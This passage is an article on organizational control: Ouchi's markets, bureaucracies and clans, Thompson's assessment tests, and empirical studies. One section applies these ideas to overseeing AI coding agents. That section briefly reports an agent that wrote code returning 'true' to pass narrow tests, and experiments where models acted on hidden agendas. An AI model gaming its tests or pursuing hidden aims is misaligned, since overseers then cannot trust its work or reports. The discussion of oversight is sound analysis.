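# Output control and behavior control, and the organizational functions each suits

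## Three ways to control delegated work

Organizational control is the part of management concerned with getting people to work toward an organization's objectives when their own objectives only partly overlap with them. The problem arises whenever one person delegates work to another, and managers have broadly three ways to handle it. Under output control, the manager judges and corrects workers by what they produce, without regard to how they produce it. Under behavior control, the manager specifies how workers are to do the job and checks that they do it that way. Under clan control, which is for work whose results and methods are both hard to judge, the organization relies on workers it has selected and trained to share its values.

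These ideas took shape in the organization theory of the 1960s and 1970s, chiefly in the work of James Thompson and William Ouchi. Both tied the choice of control to how well an organization can measure the results of work and how well it understands the process behind them. Ouchi set this out in a four-cell table. Managers now face the same choice with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks largely by themselves. Some have decided to look only at what the agents deliver, and Ouchi's examples help in working out where that is reasonable.

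### A purchasing department and a warehouse

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) begins its account of control with a puzzle about headcount in the parts distribution division of a large company, which Ouchi worked with for two years. The purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers with only 22 employees, three of them managers. The warehouse, which stored the items and filled customers' orders, had about 1,400 employees, of whom about 150 were managers. The puzzle is why purchasing needed so few people when judging the price and quality of 100,000 items sounds like the harder task.

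Part of the gap has nothing to do with control, because the 1,400 include everyone who lifted and packed the goods, whereas the people who made the parts were on the manufacturers' payrolls. It is fairer to compare the overseers. Each warehouse manager supervised about eight workers, while each member of the purchasing department dealt with about 136 manufacturers. Ouchi attributes the remaining difference to competitive bidding.

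A purchaser would send a description of the item to three or four manufacturers and ask each for a price. He considered the prices along with whatever he knew about the manufacturers' honesty, reliability and past performance, and then placed the order. He did not need to find out whether a supplier made and delivered the part as efficiently as possible, because a supplier with wasteful methods would have to quote a high price or take a loss. The purchasers' own supervisor also had an easy job, since he could check their decisions against the simple criterion of lowest cost without watching how they made them. He did insist that nobody accept a gift from a supplier under any conditions. But only one or two manufacturers could make some of the more unusual parts, and for those the company had to examine the contracts in detail and supervise the purchasers more closely.

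The warehouse foreman oversaw "pickers", who took items off the shelves, and "packers", who checked and boxed them. He had no bids to go by and learned who was working well mainly by watching. He would ask a worker why he was doing a job that way, move someone to a different task, or confront a troublemaker. At the end of the day he confirmed his impressions with a record of each worker's output.

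Ouchi imagines a warehouse manager who tries to control work through prices, as the purchasing department does, and ends up building the hierarchy he wanted to avoid. The manager must first set a price for every task, though many tasks are partly unique and have no market price. He must then find out whether each task was completed properly. A purchasing manager can sample the delivered goods, but the warehouse manager has no check that is as easy, so he writes performance standards and appoints superiors to apply them. When a task requires a team, the superiors must use their judgment to decide who contributed what. When a task suddenly becomes critical and the manager cannot price it exactly, he gives the superiors the right to order people to do it.

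### Markets, bureaucracies and clans

Ouchi drew three forms of organization from this company. For each, he asked what information it needs and what people must already agree on for it to work.

| Form | Information | Social agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Prices | Norm of reciprocity |
| Bureaucracy | Rules | Norm of reciprocity, legitimate authority |
| Clan | Traditions | Norm of reciprocity, legitimate authority, shared values and beliefs |

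Ouchi uses "norm of reciprocity" to mean an expectation of honest dealing backed by a penalty. If a trader is caught cheating, the whole community, not just the victim, punishes him. Without such a norm, every buyer would have to pay for surveillance, exhaustive contracts and enforcement, and these costs can grow until the market fails. Where the norm holds, prices provide nearly all the other control needed, because a price already contains a comparison between alternatives.

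A rule contains no such comparison, so a manager with a budget or a production standard has to observe actual performance, put a value on it and compare that value with the rule. This is why bureaucracies require so much administrative effort. Employees must also accept that a superior has the right to direct and check them within some range, which is what "legitimate authority" means. In return, the company gets flexibility, because it can write rules for perhaps 90% of events (Ouchi's figure) and leave the rest to whoever is in charge at the time.

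In a clan, the information is held in stories, rituals and customs that a newcomer may need years to absorb. Ouchi gives the example of the foreman, whose work is subtler than a picker's and would be very complicated for a warehouse manager to supervise by rules. If the manager can promote only workers who are already committed to the firm's objectives, he can skip much of the auditing. Hospitals do something similar on a larger scale, through long training that forms the values of doctors and nurses along with their skills. The *Hui* and the *Tanomoshi*, revolving-credit societies among Chinese and Japanese Americans, lent to new businesses that no bank would have financed, and left even the rate of interest unstated. They could do this because birth decided who could join, so every borrower belonged to a network of kin who knew him and upheld the same values.

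The conditions a clan needs are rare. A clan copes badly with turnover and a mixed membership, and because its members evaluate one another slowly and indirectly, it can drift far before anyone corrects it. Ouchi compared the market to the trout and the clan to the salmon, both beautiful fish that need particular conditions, and the bureaucracy to the catfish, which is ugly but can live almost anywhere.

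Clan control corresponds to clans, but output control and behavior control do not correspond to markets and bureaucracies respectively, because a bureaucracy can use either. The warehouse foreman used both, watching his workers during the day and reading their output records at the end of it. A bureaucracy's rules may prescribe a procedure or set a standard for quantity or quality. *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) likewise describes superiors as comparing "behavior or output" with a standard.

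The purchasing department shows how easily the two sets get confused. The purchasers controlled the manufacturers through a market, but the company controlled the purchasers through a bureaucracy. The director hired them on employment contracts, gave them orders and evaluated their performance. When their supervisor checked that they had bought at the lowest cost, he was exercising output control inside a hierarchy. Ouchi distinguishes a true price from an output target by asking whether it needs a boss to enforce it. A sales quota does, whereas a department head who is free to take the best price inside the firm, and who profits by doing so, needs no boss to enforce that price.

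### Trust or monitoring

Goal incongruence is the degree to which a worker's aims differ from the organization's. Ouchi assumed that every organization has some, and he thought the amount a manager could tolerate depended on how precisely the manager could assess performance. A worker's aims hardly matter if the assessment is precise, because the worker gains only by performing well. When the assessment is vague, workers can serve their own interests unnoticed, so the organization is safe only if their aims roughly match its own. Ouchi summarized this by saying that people who work together must be able either to trust each other or to monitor each other closely.

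His 1980 paper sorts the three forms by this trade-off. A market is efficient when performance is easy to assess, and it tolerates a good deal of self-interest. A clan is efficient when performance is hard to assess but aims are closely aligned. Bureaucracy suits the middle, where performance is moderately hard to assess and aims are moderately misaligned. Ouchi's example of the middle is a steel mill with 10,000 workers. Each could in principle be an independent contractor who sold his services to the next man along the line, but nobody can say what one worker's contribution to a ton of steel is worth, so the mill employs and supervises them all. Ouchi speculated that where performance is very hard to assess and aims diverge widely, control may be purely ceremonial, and his example was school systems. He argued that they survive because society accepts their purposes as necessary, although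 nobody knows whether the schools are actually pursuing them.

An organization can spend money at the start to find people it can trust, who already have the right skills and values, or it can hire more or less anyone and keep paying for supervision. Ouchi argued that close, explicit monitoring also offends people's sense of autonomy, so they comply without enthusiasm and then need even more supervision. The parts company illustrates this theory but cannot test it, because it is a single case that Ouchi chose himself.

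### Results, effects, and the work of AI agents

Ouchi used "outputs" to mean results in general, but here we distinguish outputs from outcomes. An output is what the work delivers, such as a sale, a code change or a report. An outcome is the effect the organization wanted from that output, and it may appear much later or never become visible. The purchaser's output was an order at a good price. The outcome the company cared about was presumably a stock of parts that worked once customers had fitted them. A purchaser who bought the cheapest parts could look excellent on price for months before customers found that the parts failed. This may be why Ouchi's purchasers weighed a supplier's reliability alongside his bid.

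The distinction matters for AI-staffed functions, which are departments where AI agents do most of the work under human direction. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), for example, describes how a software team at OpenAI built an internal product in five months. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all the code, about a million lines. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed code changes). Their job was to decide what to build, turn users' comments into acceptance criteria and, in Lopopolo's words, "validate outcomes". They could review the code but did not have to, and over time they handed nearly all reviewing to other agents.

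Lopopolo gives a rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At the average size of those changes, an engineer who read everything would face more than 2,000 lines of new code daily, in addition to the trace, which is the record of an agent's actions, tool calls, messages and visible reasoning during a task. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. Lopopolo calls human time and attention the team's one truly scarce resource. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has also become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

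Outcome-only oversight means judging an AI agent by its outputs and outcomes alone, without inspecting its steps. Its main attraction is that agents take more steps than people can read. At least one team has a written rule against human inspection. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, lists "Code must not be reviewed by humans" among the principles of his group at the software company StrongDM. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, had visited the group and was impressed, though he noted that its product managed user permissions, and that security software was the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises the legal difficulty that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work, when in this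 arrangement nobody did.

Most users of agents seem to be moving in the same direction without going as far. The Decoder, describing Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. They no longer approve every action but still loosely monitor the process, much as the foreman did. Nearly all of this experience comes from programming, and the study, published in early 2026, found few agents at work in other fields.

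In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind draw a distinction close to Ouchi's between light monitoring, which checks only the final result, and intensive monitoring, which follows the work as it proceeds. (They call the light form "outcome-level", although it checks the output.) They accept that long reasoning traces wear out the people who have to verify them, but they consider intensive monitoring essential for long-running or critical tasks, and for tasks where the method matters as much as the result.

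Whether Ouchi's trade-off applies to agents depends on whether their aims can diverge from those of the people who deploy them. *Workerville* (2026), a paper on agent safety, assumes they can. It treats the user as a principal and the agent as a delegate whose objectives may differ from the user's and whose behavior the user cannot fully observe. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they acknowledge experiments in which models behaved as if they had one. Even without a hidden agenda, an agent can go wrong because its developers trained it on an imperfect statement of what they wanted, or because it exploits a loophole in the measure they use to score it. For a manager, the effect is much the same as goal incongruence in an employee.

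The social side of Ouchi's theory applies less well to agents. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue", because they divide up work as people do but without the trust, authority and socialization that human organizations rely on. This may help the manager in one way, since close monitoring presumably does not make an agent resentful as it does an employee. But it also removes safeguards that the purchasers had. They could ignore their suppliers' methods because rival bids showed what a part was worth, and because a supplier who cheated risked his reputation with every buyer in the trade. A manager who accepts an agent's work because it passes a test usually has neither safeguard. In Ouchi's terms, he is running a bureaucracy on output standards he set himself, and he depends on having written them well. StrongDM's early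 tests were not written well enough. McCarthy recounts that the agent soon began writing code that simply returned "true", which was enough to pass a narrowly written test but useless as software.

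## Ouchi's table and Thompson's three tests

An output standard like StrongDM's tests is useful only if it measures the result the organization wants, and a rule about how to work is useful only if somebody knows that following it produces that result. Ouchi's four-cell table sorts work by output measurability, which is how well a manager can judge the result, and process knowledge, which is how well the organization knows which steps lead to it. Ouchi gave an example for each cell.

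| | Perfect process knowledge | Imperfect process knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| High output measurability | Behavior control or output control (Apollo program) | Output control (women's boutique) |
| Low output measurability | Behavior control (tin-can plant) | Clan control (research laboratory) |

Ouchi reasoned that controlling an organization requires monitoring, and that a manager can monitor essentially only what employees do and the results. The table therefore shows what a manager can still monitor when one or both of these are unavailable.

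### Ouchi's four examples

The engineers at a tin-can plant know exactly how its workers and machines turn metal into cans. A supervisor who watches this process and sees everything go as specified knows that the cans are good without inspecting them.

The plant is an odd choice for this part of the table, because tin cans are about as easy to count and test as any product. Ouchi shows only that the plant could do without measuring its output, not that it cannot measure it. Sterilizing surgical instruments is a better example. A nurse cannot see whether a scalpel is sterile, and testing it would mean opening the sterile pack. Hospitals therefore rely mainly on controlling the temperature, pressure and length of the sterilizing cycle.

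The buyer for a high-fashion women's boutique decides which dresses the shop will stock. Ouchi thought that we cannot understand what makes a buyer successful, so no manager could write rules to guarantee success. But a manager can measure each buyer's results precisely, using her sales volume, her profit margin, how quickly her stock sells and how far the shop has to mark down her leftover dresses. Ouchi does not explain why the manager should use several figures, but a buyer judged on only one could easily improve it in the wrong way. If she ordered very few dresses, she would have almost nothing left to mark down, and the problem would show only in her sales volume.

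Under output control, Ouchi still expected a superior to follow the buyer's figures closely and order corrections in her decisions. However, a superior who does not know what makes a good buyer can see that something has gone wrong without knowing what to change. He can reasonably cut her budget or replace her, but he has less basis for telling her to order fewer green dresses.

The Apollo program, which sent astronauts to the moon, could have used either form of control. Its engineers could specify every step of the journey, and the capsule's return or loss would be an unmistakable result. Ouchi advises choosing the cheaper form in such cases. For Apollo that was behavior control, with hundreds of ground controllers monitoring every step, because the cost of a single failure was prohibitive.

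A research laboratory at a large corporation can use neither behavior control nor output control. Nobody can write rules that lead to scientific breakthroughs, and the company may have to wait ten, twenty or even fifty years to measure a discovery's success, which is too late to help it decide which scientists to support now. The laboratory relies instead on recruiting a few people whose long training has taught them to value science, and on ceremonies that reinforce those values. Ouchi's examples are the "hazing" of newcomers in seminars, trips to meetings of professional societies, and writing articles for scholarly journals. He thought such rituals reward the attitudes most likely to lead to success and remind everyone what they are trying to achieve, even if they cannot tell whether they are achieving it. He knew that many people regard the rituals as quaint, useless or even harmful.

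Ouchi treats journal articles as a ceremony, although a manager could easily count them. A laboratory that paid its scientists by the article would be using output control, and it would get many articles when the company wanted new products. Ouchi warns that where precise measurement is impossible, a control system built on measurements is likely to reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior" and eventually lead the organization into decline. A clan judges people by their values and motivation, so it can tolerate wide differences in how they work. This tolerance encourages experiment when nobody knows which method will succeed. Ouchi also describes an eager young manager who sees no controls in such an organization and starts installing some, only to run into the ceremonies that were already working.

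Ouchi thought that many organizations, particularly manufacturers in stable industries, suit behavior control or output control. Public agencies, service firms and companies in fast-growing technologies may not, and he speculated that perhaps they should use clan control. His four examples are thought experiments. He asks readers to suppose that they are designing controls for a boutique or a laboratory, and gives no data from either. Little real work reaches "perfect" process knowledge. Researchers such as Kathleen Eisenhardt, who restated the table in her own terms, tested it later.

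### Thompson's three tests

James Thompson, a professor of business administration and sociology at Indiana University, wrote about a similar problem twelve years before Ouchi's table appeared. In chapter 7 of *Organizations in Action* (1967), he considered how people judge whether an organization, or a department within it, is doing well. These people include the organization's own managers, as well as the customers, suppliers, regulators and other outsiders it deals with, whom he called its "task environment".

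Thompson thought that the kind of assessment depends on two variables. One is the standard of desirability, the assessors' idea of what counts as a good result. It may be clear (Thompson's word is "crystallized"), or it may be ambiguous because people want different things or have not decided what they want. The other variable is how fully the assessors think they understand cause and effect, that is, which actions produce which results.

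When the standard is clear and the beliefs are complete, assessors can use an efficiency test. They ask whether the organization achieved its result at the lowest possible cost, or whether it got as much as possible out of what it spent. The manager of a can plant can do this because he knows how many cans a ton of metal should yield, and if the plant makes fewer, it is wasting metal.

When the standard is clear but the causal beliefs are incomplete, assessors have to use an instrumental test, which shows only whether the organization achieved the result. Suppose sixty volunteers search for a lost hiker and find him alive after two days. Everyone agrees that the search succeeded, but nobody can tell whether it was efficient, because nobody knows whether thirty volunteers would have found him just as quickly.

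When the standard is ambiguous, assessors use a social test, which relies on the opinions of people or groups whose judgment they accept. A museum's trustees may disagree about whether preserving its collection, teaching schoolchildren or attracting tourists matters most. Even if they know exactly how to achieve each aim, they cannot measure the museum's efficiency, because they have not agreed on what to count as its result. They can still find out what curators, critics and donors think of the museum.

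Nickols (2019), in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, reproduces Thompson's Proposition 7.1, which is that "under norms of rationality" assessors prefer efficiency tests to instrumental tests, and instrumental tests to social tests. Thompson used "norms of rationality" to mean the expectation that an organization will choose sensible means to its ends. Assessors who hold an organization to that expectation will want the test that shows the most. An efficiency test shows that the organization succeeded without waste. An instrumental test shows that it succeeded, but not whether it was wasteful. A social test shows that certain people approve of the organization, and they may be going by its reputation.

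Assessors may also use the test they prefer even when they have no grounds for using it. The museum's accountant can easily calculate the cost per visitor, and a trustee who likes efficiency tests may start to rely on it before the board has decided whether the museum's purpose is to attract visitors.

Thompson thought that organizations try to influence these verdicts. He argued that they try to show improvement on their own past when their surroundings are stable, and to compare well with similar organizations when their surroundings are changing. If they cannot improve on every measure at once, they hold some steady and improve on those that interest the outsiders they most depend on. When outsiders lack the technical ability to judge the work, or when people believe that nobody fully understands its causes and effects, organizations look for "extrinsic" measures, meaning evidence from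 outside the work. A hospital whose patients cannot judge surgery may point to its surgeons' degrees. Individual employees respond to measures in much the same way. In chapter 9, Thompson proposed that people with too much to do are tempted to choose the tasks that will improve their scores, and that people with alternatives are tempted to report their successes and suppress evidence of their failures.

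### Judging a department when nobody is sure what works

Managers face the same problem with departments inside their organization. Thompson expected them to judge each department by its past efficiency when the technology is perfected and the environment is stable. When causal knowledge is only "reasonably complete", he expected them to still try this but to allow for how departments affect one another, so that they don't blame an assembly line for parts that arrived late.

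When managers know that their causal knowledge is incomplete, they judge a department by how well it fits in with the rest of the organization, because efficiency no longer works as a test. What they measure depends on how the organization coordinates its departments, and propositions 7.8a to 7.8c cover three cases.

| How the organization coordinates departments | What managers measure | For example |
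|---|---|---|
| Rules (7.8a) | Whether the department follows the rules | Social-work offices that must all assess families by the same procedure |
| Scheduling (7.8b) | Whether it fills its quota | A design studio that must send a clothing factory forty designs each season |
| Mutual adjustment (7.8c) | How much confidence coordinate units, the departments working alongside it, have in it | A hospital's psychiatrists, as judged by other doctors who treat the same patients |

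Managers who measure rule-following in this way have different reasons from managers who use Ouchi's behavior control, though the two practices can look alike. The supervisor at the can plant enforces a procedure because it reliably produces good cans, so if workers always follow it, the cans are almost certainly sound. The managers of the social-work offices enforce theirs because offices that all work the same way are easier to coordinate. They don't know whether the procedure helps families, so an office that follows it perfectly may still do them no good.

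Quotas have a similar weakness. Forty designs will keep the factory busy, but managers can't tell from that number whether anyone will buy the clothes. The confidence of other departments comes closest to clan control, since it depends on the judgment of colleagues who see the work and may understand it. But those colleagues may think well of a department mainly because it causes them no trouble.

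Few colleagues can judge a department that runs largely by itself and uses an imperfect technology. Thompson expected managers to measure such departments by extrinsic standards. Ouchi's research laboratory seems to be one, and its parent company might judge it by the prizes its scientists win.

Thompson offered little direct evidence for any of this. Miner, in *Sociological Open Systems Theory*, counts 59 numbered and 34 subsidiary propositions in the book and describes them as conceptual, unlike those in James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1958), which drew on the empirical research available at the time. *J.D. Thompson's Organizations in Action 50th anniversary* (Barbini and Masino, 2017) includes a survey of 102 handbooks and theoretical works on organizations, 60 of which discussed Thompson. The discussions concentrated on uncertainty, technology, interdependence and coordination,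 all from the early part of his book. The survey was not a random sample, but it suggests that later writers have paid much less attention to chapter 7, on assessment, than to the chapters before it.

### Where Ouchi and Thompson differ

Ouchi's 1979 paper cites Thompson as one of the writers who treat control as a process of testing, measuring and giving feedback. Both thought that the right way to judge work depends on how well people understand its causes and effects. But Ouchi also asks whether anyone can measure the result, while Thompson asks whether people agree on which results are desirable. The answers often coincide, as in the can plant, where everyone wants sound cans and anyone can count them. When the answers differ, the same job can call for a different kind of control under Ouchi's table than under Thompson's tests.

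Sterilizing surgical instruments is one such job. Everyone agrees that the instruments should be sterile, and the hospital knows how to sterilize them. By Thompson's variables, it should use an efficiency test, such as the cost of each sterile tray. But the hospital can count only the trays that went through the machine, not the ones that are sterile, and a worker could lower the cost per tray by cutting the cycle short. By Ouchi's table, the hospital should use behavior control and check that the worker ran the full cycle at the right temperature and pressure. Ouchi gives the better advice here, because Thompson's variables leave out whether anyone can see the result.

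A police officer on patrol presents the opposite difficulty. Her department can count her arrests with hardly any error, so a quick reading of Ouchi's table suggests output control. But some residents may want her to arrest people for every minor offense, and others may want her to settle most disputes with a warning. In Thompson's terms, the standard is ambiguous and the department needs a social test. It might ask residents, shopkeepers and the local courts how much confidence they have in her.

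Ouchi could fairly object that he wrote about measuring "the performance that is desired", and that arrests do not qualify until the department has decided that it wants them. But then his table assumes an answer to Thompson's question. Ouchi knew that organizations often lack one, since the same paper cites Simon's argument that most of them do not have a single or integrated set of goals. It therefore makes sense for a manager to settle Thompson's question before using Ouchi's table, because people who cannot agree on what they want from a job may end up accurately measuring something they do not want.

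Thompson's distinction between efficiency and success also applies to output control. The boutique's manager can apply an instrumental test by checking whether a buyer made a profit. But because he does not know what makes buyers successful, he cannot tell whether someone else with the same budget would have earned twice as much. He can only compare her with other buyers, as Thompson expected organizations to compare themselves with their peers when their surroundings keep changing.

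Ouchi and Thompson also treat causal knowledge differently. Thompson's variable is what assessors believe about cause and effect, and a belief can be complete but wrong. European doctors, for example, bled their patients for centuries because they were confident it cured them, and they could have tested the practice's efficiency by comparing the costs of lancets and leeches. Thompson's account seems accurate as a description of how confident people assess their work. But Ouchi was advising managers on how to design controls, and for that purpose the belief has to be true, because a hospital that enforced bleeding through strict behavior control would only have harmed its patients more consistently.

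### Mixing the forms

Ouchi wrote that we will never observe a pure market, bureaucracy or clan, because every real organization contains some features of each. The manager's task is to decide which form to emphasize in each division, department or job.

A hospital combines several forms of control. It controls its surgeons largely as a clan does, but relies on a fixed procedure for sterilizing instruments. It may set its billing office a target for how many invoices to send out each week. The forms also mix within a single job. A hospital trusts a surgeon to decide whether to operate, but still requires someone to count the sponges before she closes the wound.

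## What studies of real organizations found

Ouchi's table is advice about which control managers should use. Before publishing it, he had surveyed real organizations to find out which controls managers do use, and why. Such surveys can explain managers' choices, but showing that the choices were good requires a measure of performance, and most studies that include one came later.

### When managers watch and when they count

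In 1975, Ouchi and Maryann Maguire compared behavior control, which they treated as personal surveillance, with output control among employees at five levels of hierarchy. They found that the two were independent. How closely a manager watched his subordinates did little to predict how much he relied on their output figures. Earlier writers had argued that the two are substitutes, so that a manager who did a lot of one would do less of the other.

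The two controls also had different causes. Managers used behavior control when they understood how particular actions led to results, because only then could they give useful instructions. This fits the half of Ouchi's table that concerns process knowledge. But managers used output control when they needed to provide legitimate evidence of performance, which is different from being able to measure output well.

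Suppose the head of a complaints department has to defend her budget. She can report that her staff closed 4,000 complaints last month, even if she suspects that many of the customers gave up. The figure helps her case, but it is a poor measure of which of her staff are good at the job. If managers often collect figures to defend their budgets, we cannot conclude that a department's output is measurable just because somebody measures it.

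In the 1975 study, task characteristics and other facts about individual employees explained about 25% of the variation in control. Ouchi (1977), in *The relationship between organizational structure and organizational control*, studied whole organizations, using data from 78 department-store companies, and found that the companies' structure and the kind of customers they served explained about 33%. These figures are respectable for survey research, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

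Ouchi also found that larger department-store companies made more use of output measures. He attributed this to how a company's structure changes as it grows, including the number of levels in the hierarchy, the division into departments, and how similar the tasks within a department are. The head of a forty-store chain can't watch the salespeople as the owner of a single shop can, but he can compare the stores' sales figures.

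In 1978, Ouchi studied whether managers control their subordinates the way their own bosses control them. For example, a store manager whom head office judges by sales might judge his department heads by theirs. Ouchi combined 2,363 questionnaires into data on 215 departments. Output control passed through three levels of the hierarchy with relatively little loss. Behavior control showed almost no consistency between levels, so a manager whose boss watched him closely was hardly more likely to watch his subordinates closely.

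Ouchi concluded that behavior control depends on local conditions. A store manager can divide a sales target among his departments, but advice on how to fit shoes does not help the people selling furniture. Senior managers who care about how people do the work therefore need someone near the work who understands it, because they cannot just pass instructions down the hierarchy.

### Pay in 54 shops

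Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested a version of Ouchi's theory on how shops pay their salespeople. She counted a salary or an hourly wage as behavior control and any pay plan that included commission as output control.

She combined Ouchi's ideas with some from agency theory, the part of economics that deals with delegating work to someone the employer cannot fully observe. The employer can buy better information about what the worker does or reward the worker for results, and should choose whichever costs less. Rewarding results has a hidden cost because most people want extra pay for bearing risk. A salesperson on commission, for example, loses money when a new competitor opens across the street.

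Eisenhardt approached all 95 specialty shops in a suburban shopping center in the San Francisco Bay Area and got usable answers from 54. They sold clothes, cameras, toys, shoes, cheese and sporting goods, and averaged about eight employees. The manager of each shop filled in a questionnaire, and in 43 shops one or two salespeople also answered questions. Eisenhardt left out clan control, partly because these shops did not select their staff rigorously, rarely promoted them and soon lost them.

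She called process knowledge "task programmability". She measured it by asking how much service the shop offered, how much effort customers put into choosing the product, how many minutes a salesperson spent with the average buyer, and how long a new salesperson took to learn the job. More service, effort, time or training meant a less programmable job. She combined the answers into one score. The table lists her four predictions. A larger F value means stronger evidence that the factor mattered.

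| A shop is more likely to pay a salary when | Measured by | F |
|---|---|---|
| Selling is more programmable | Service, customer effort, selling time, training time | 27.8 |
| The manager can watch the staff more easily | Floor area, number of employees, salespeople per supervisor | 6.1 |
| Commissions are more of a burden to administer | Number of shops in the chain, private or public ownership | 4.7 |
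| Sales are more uncertain | Number of competitors, failure rates in that line of business | 3.6 |

All four factors worked in the direction she predicted, though the evidence on uncertainty was weak (significant only at the 10% level). Together they explained 49% of the variation in how the shops paid. Neither the price of the goods nor the proportion of men on the staff explained the pattern.

Using a formula based on the four factors, Eisenhardt correctly classified 45 of the 54 shops (83%) as paying salaries or commission. Guessing "salary" for every shop would have been right for 33 (61%). The improvement is substantial, but she tested the formula on the same shops she had derived it from, and reports no test on others. It would probably be somewhat less accurate in another shopping center.

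The measure of programmability also mixes knowing how a job should be done with being able to monitor it. Eisenhardt treated service as hard to program partly because it is hard to monitor, but a camera shop may know exactly how to sell a camera and still be unable to listen to every conversation at the counter. Its long training period would count as a sign of low programmability, though it may mean that the shop has a lot of process knowledge to teach. Her strongest result therefore shows that shops pay commission when selling involves a lot of personal service, but not whether they do so because nobody knows the right way to sell or because nobody can see whether the staff are selling that way.

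Eisenhardt did not check whether the shops that fitted her theory made more money. She argued that retailing is close to a competitive market, so the practices we observe there should be efficient. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a shop with low rent can survive for years with a mediocre pay plan, and shops may copy their neighbors' plans.

### Which controls go with better performance

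Sihag and Rijsdijk (2018), in *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes*, looked at performance directly through a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies. It covered 108 studies with 120 separate samples and almost 24,000 observations. Some of the studies were about managers and their employees, and others about companies and their suppliers or partners.

All three forms of control were associated with better performance. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

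| | Output control | Behavior control | Clan control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Information systems development | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Sales | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| New product development | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Human resource management | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

These effects are modest. A correlation of 0.24 means that output control accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance, and even clan control accounts for only about 10%. Sihag and Rijsdijk point out that other factors management researchers study, such as a firm's strategic resources, have effects of about the same size.

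The correlations also vary widely between settings. The true correlation between output control and performance should fall between −0.22 and 0.61 in 95% of settings, and the ranges for behavior control and clan control are nearly as wide. In some organizations, then, more control probably goes with worse performance, even though the average correlations are positive.

Most of the studies also relied on people's own reports of how well they or their organizations were doing. For output control, 82 samples used such reports and only seven used archival records, such as sales or profit figures. The average correlation in those seven was 0.14, which was not clearly different from zero. Sihag and Rijsdijk found no significant difference between self-reports and records, but with only seven archival samples they could have missed quite a large one.

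Greater control may also be a result of good performance, since a successful company may have more time and money to spend on it. Studies that followed organizations over time found similar correlations (0.20 for output control, 0.29 for behavior control and 0.30 for clan control), which makes this explanation less likely. They do not rule out that good managers both control their staff carefully and get better results for other reasons.

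As we would expect from Ouchi's table, behavior control had a stronger relationship with performance in systems development and sales than in product development and human resources. Sihag and Rijsdijk explain that systems development and sales follow identifiable procedures, while the other tasks are more complex. These results support Ouchi only loosely, because "sales" includes both checkout clerks and people who spend a year selling one jet engine, and the figure for behavior control in product development comes from just eight samples.

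For output control and clan control, the differences between tasks were not statistically significant. An earlier conference version, Sihag and Rijsdijk (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Organizational Controls*, reported that output control worked better for developing products and systems than for selling. The later article does not support that finding, so it would be unwise to rely on the earlier version for it. The researchers also lacked the data to directly test output measurability, observability and process knowledge, which are the variables that matter most to Ouchi's argument.

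The result for clan control is harder to reconcile with Ouchi's table. He recommended it for settings like research laboratories, but it had the strongest relationship with performance overall, and also when Sihag and Rijsdijk looked separately at efficiency, adaptability, coordination and employees' wellbeing. They suggest that shared values make people want to do the work well for its own sake, though they say this needs further investigation. Ouchi could reply that clan control is useful almost anywhere but takes too many resources to build where counting output would be enough. The meta-analysis cannot settle this, because a correlation with performance leaves out much of what it took to set up the control.

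Output control had one bad result. When the researchers held the other controls constant, more output control went with worse coordination, cooperation and flow of information (a coefficient of −0.15). This figure is uncertain because it comes from only six samples, but it is what we might expect if people with their own targets spend less time helping their colleagues.

### Substitutes, independent or complements

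Researchers have disagreed for decades about how the forms of control fit together, partly because they have asked two different questions. One is whether managers who use more of one form of control use less of another. The other is whether a form of control works better or worse when managers combine it with another.

Eisenhardt disagreed with Ouchi and Maguire about what managers do. She found that small chains, for which commissions were a burden to administer, also had the shops where managers could watch their staff most easily. She took this to show that close supervision and commission substitute for each other. But she inferred supervision from floor space and staff numbers, and did not measure how much managers watched their staff. A small family business is likely to have a small shop and a simple pay system whether or not its owner sees supervision as a substitute for commission.

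Her either/or classification also made mixtures hard to detect, because a shop that used both controls heavily could be recorded as using output control alone. Most of the shops she counted as using output control paid a salary as well as a commission, and her interviews suggested that managers generally evaluated salespeople by watching them.

The larger body of evidence suggests that managers who use more of one control also tend to use more of the other. Across 76 samples, Sihag and Rijsdijk found a correlation of 0.53 between output control and behavior control. Some of this correlation may come from the questionnaires, since someone who thinks of their company as strict may give high scores to every question about control. *Taking Stock of Research on the Levers of Control with Meta-Analytic Methods*, which used 58 samples and 10,374 observations, found that organizations also combined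 the four "levers" in a different classification of controls.

It is less clear whether organizations gain anything by combining the controls. Those who consider the controls substitutes argue that a second one is often redundant. If the manager can already tell from the results that a job went well, paying someone to watch it only adds cost, and employees who feel distrusted may behave worse. Ouchi seems to have taken this side when he advised choosing the cheaper control for the Apollo program, although his study with Maguire had found that managers did not treat the two as substitutes. Those who consider the controls complements argue that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. For example, a salesperson judged only by results may never find out what she is doing wrong, but a manager who also watches her can tell her.

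Sihag and Rijsdijk concluded that the controls are complements, but their method cannot really show this. They began with the relationship between output control and performance when the other two controls are held constant, which was 0.10. They then added an indirect effect, calculated from how strongly output control goes together with the other controls and how strongly those go with performance:

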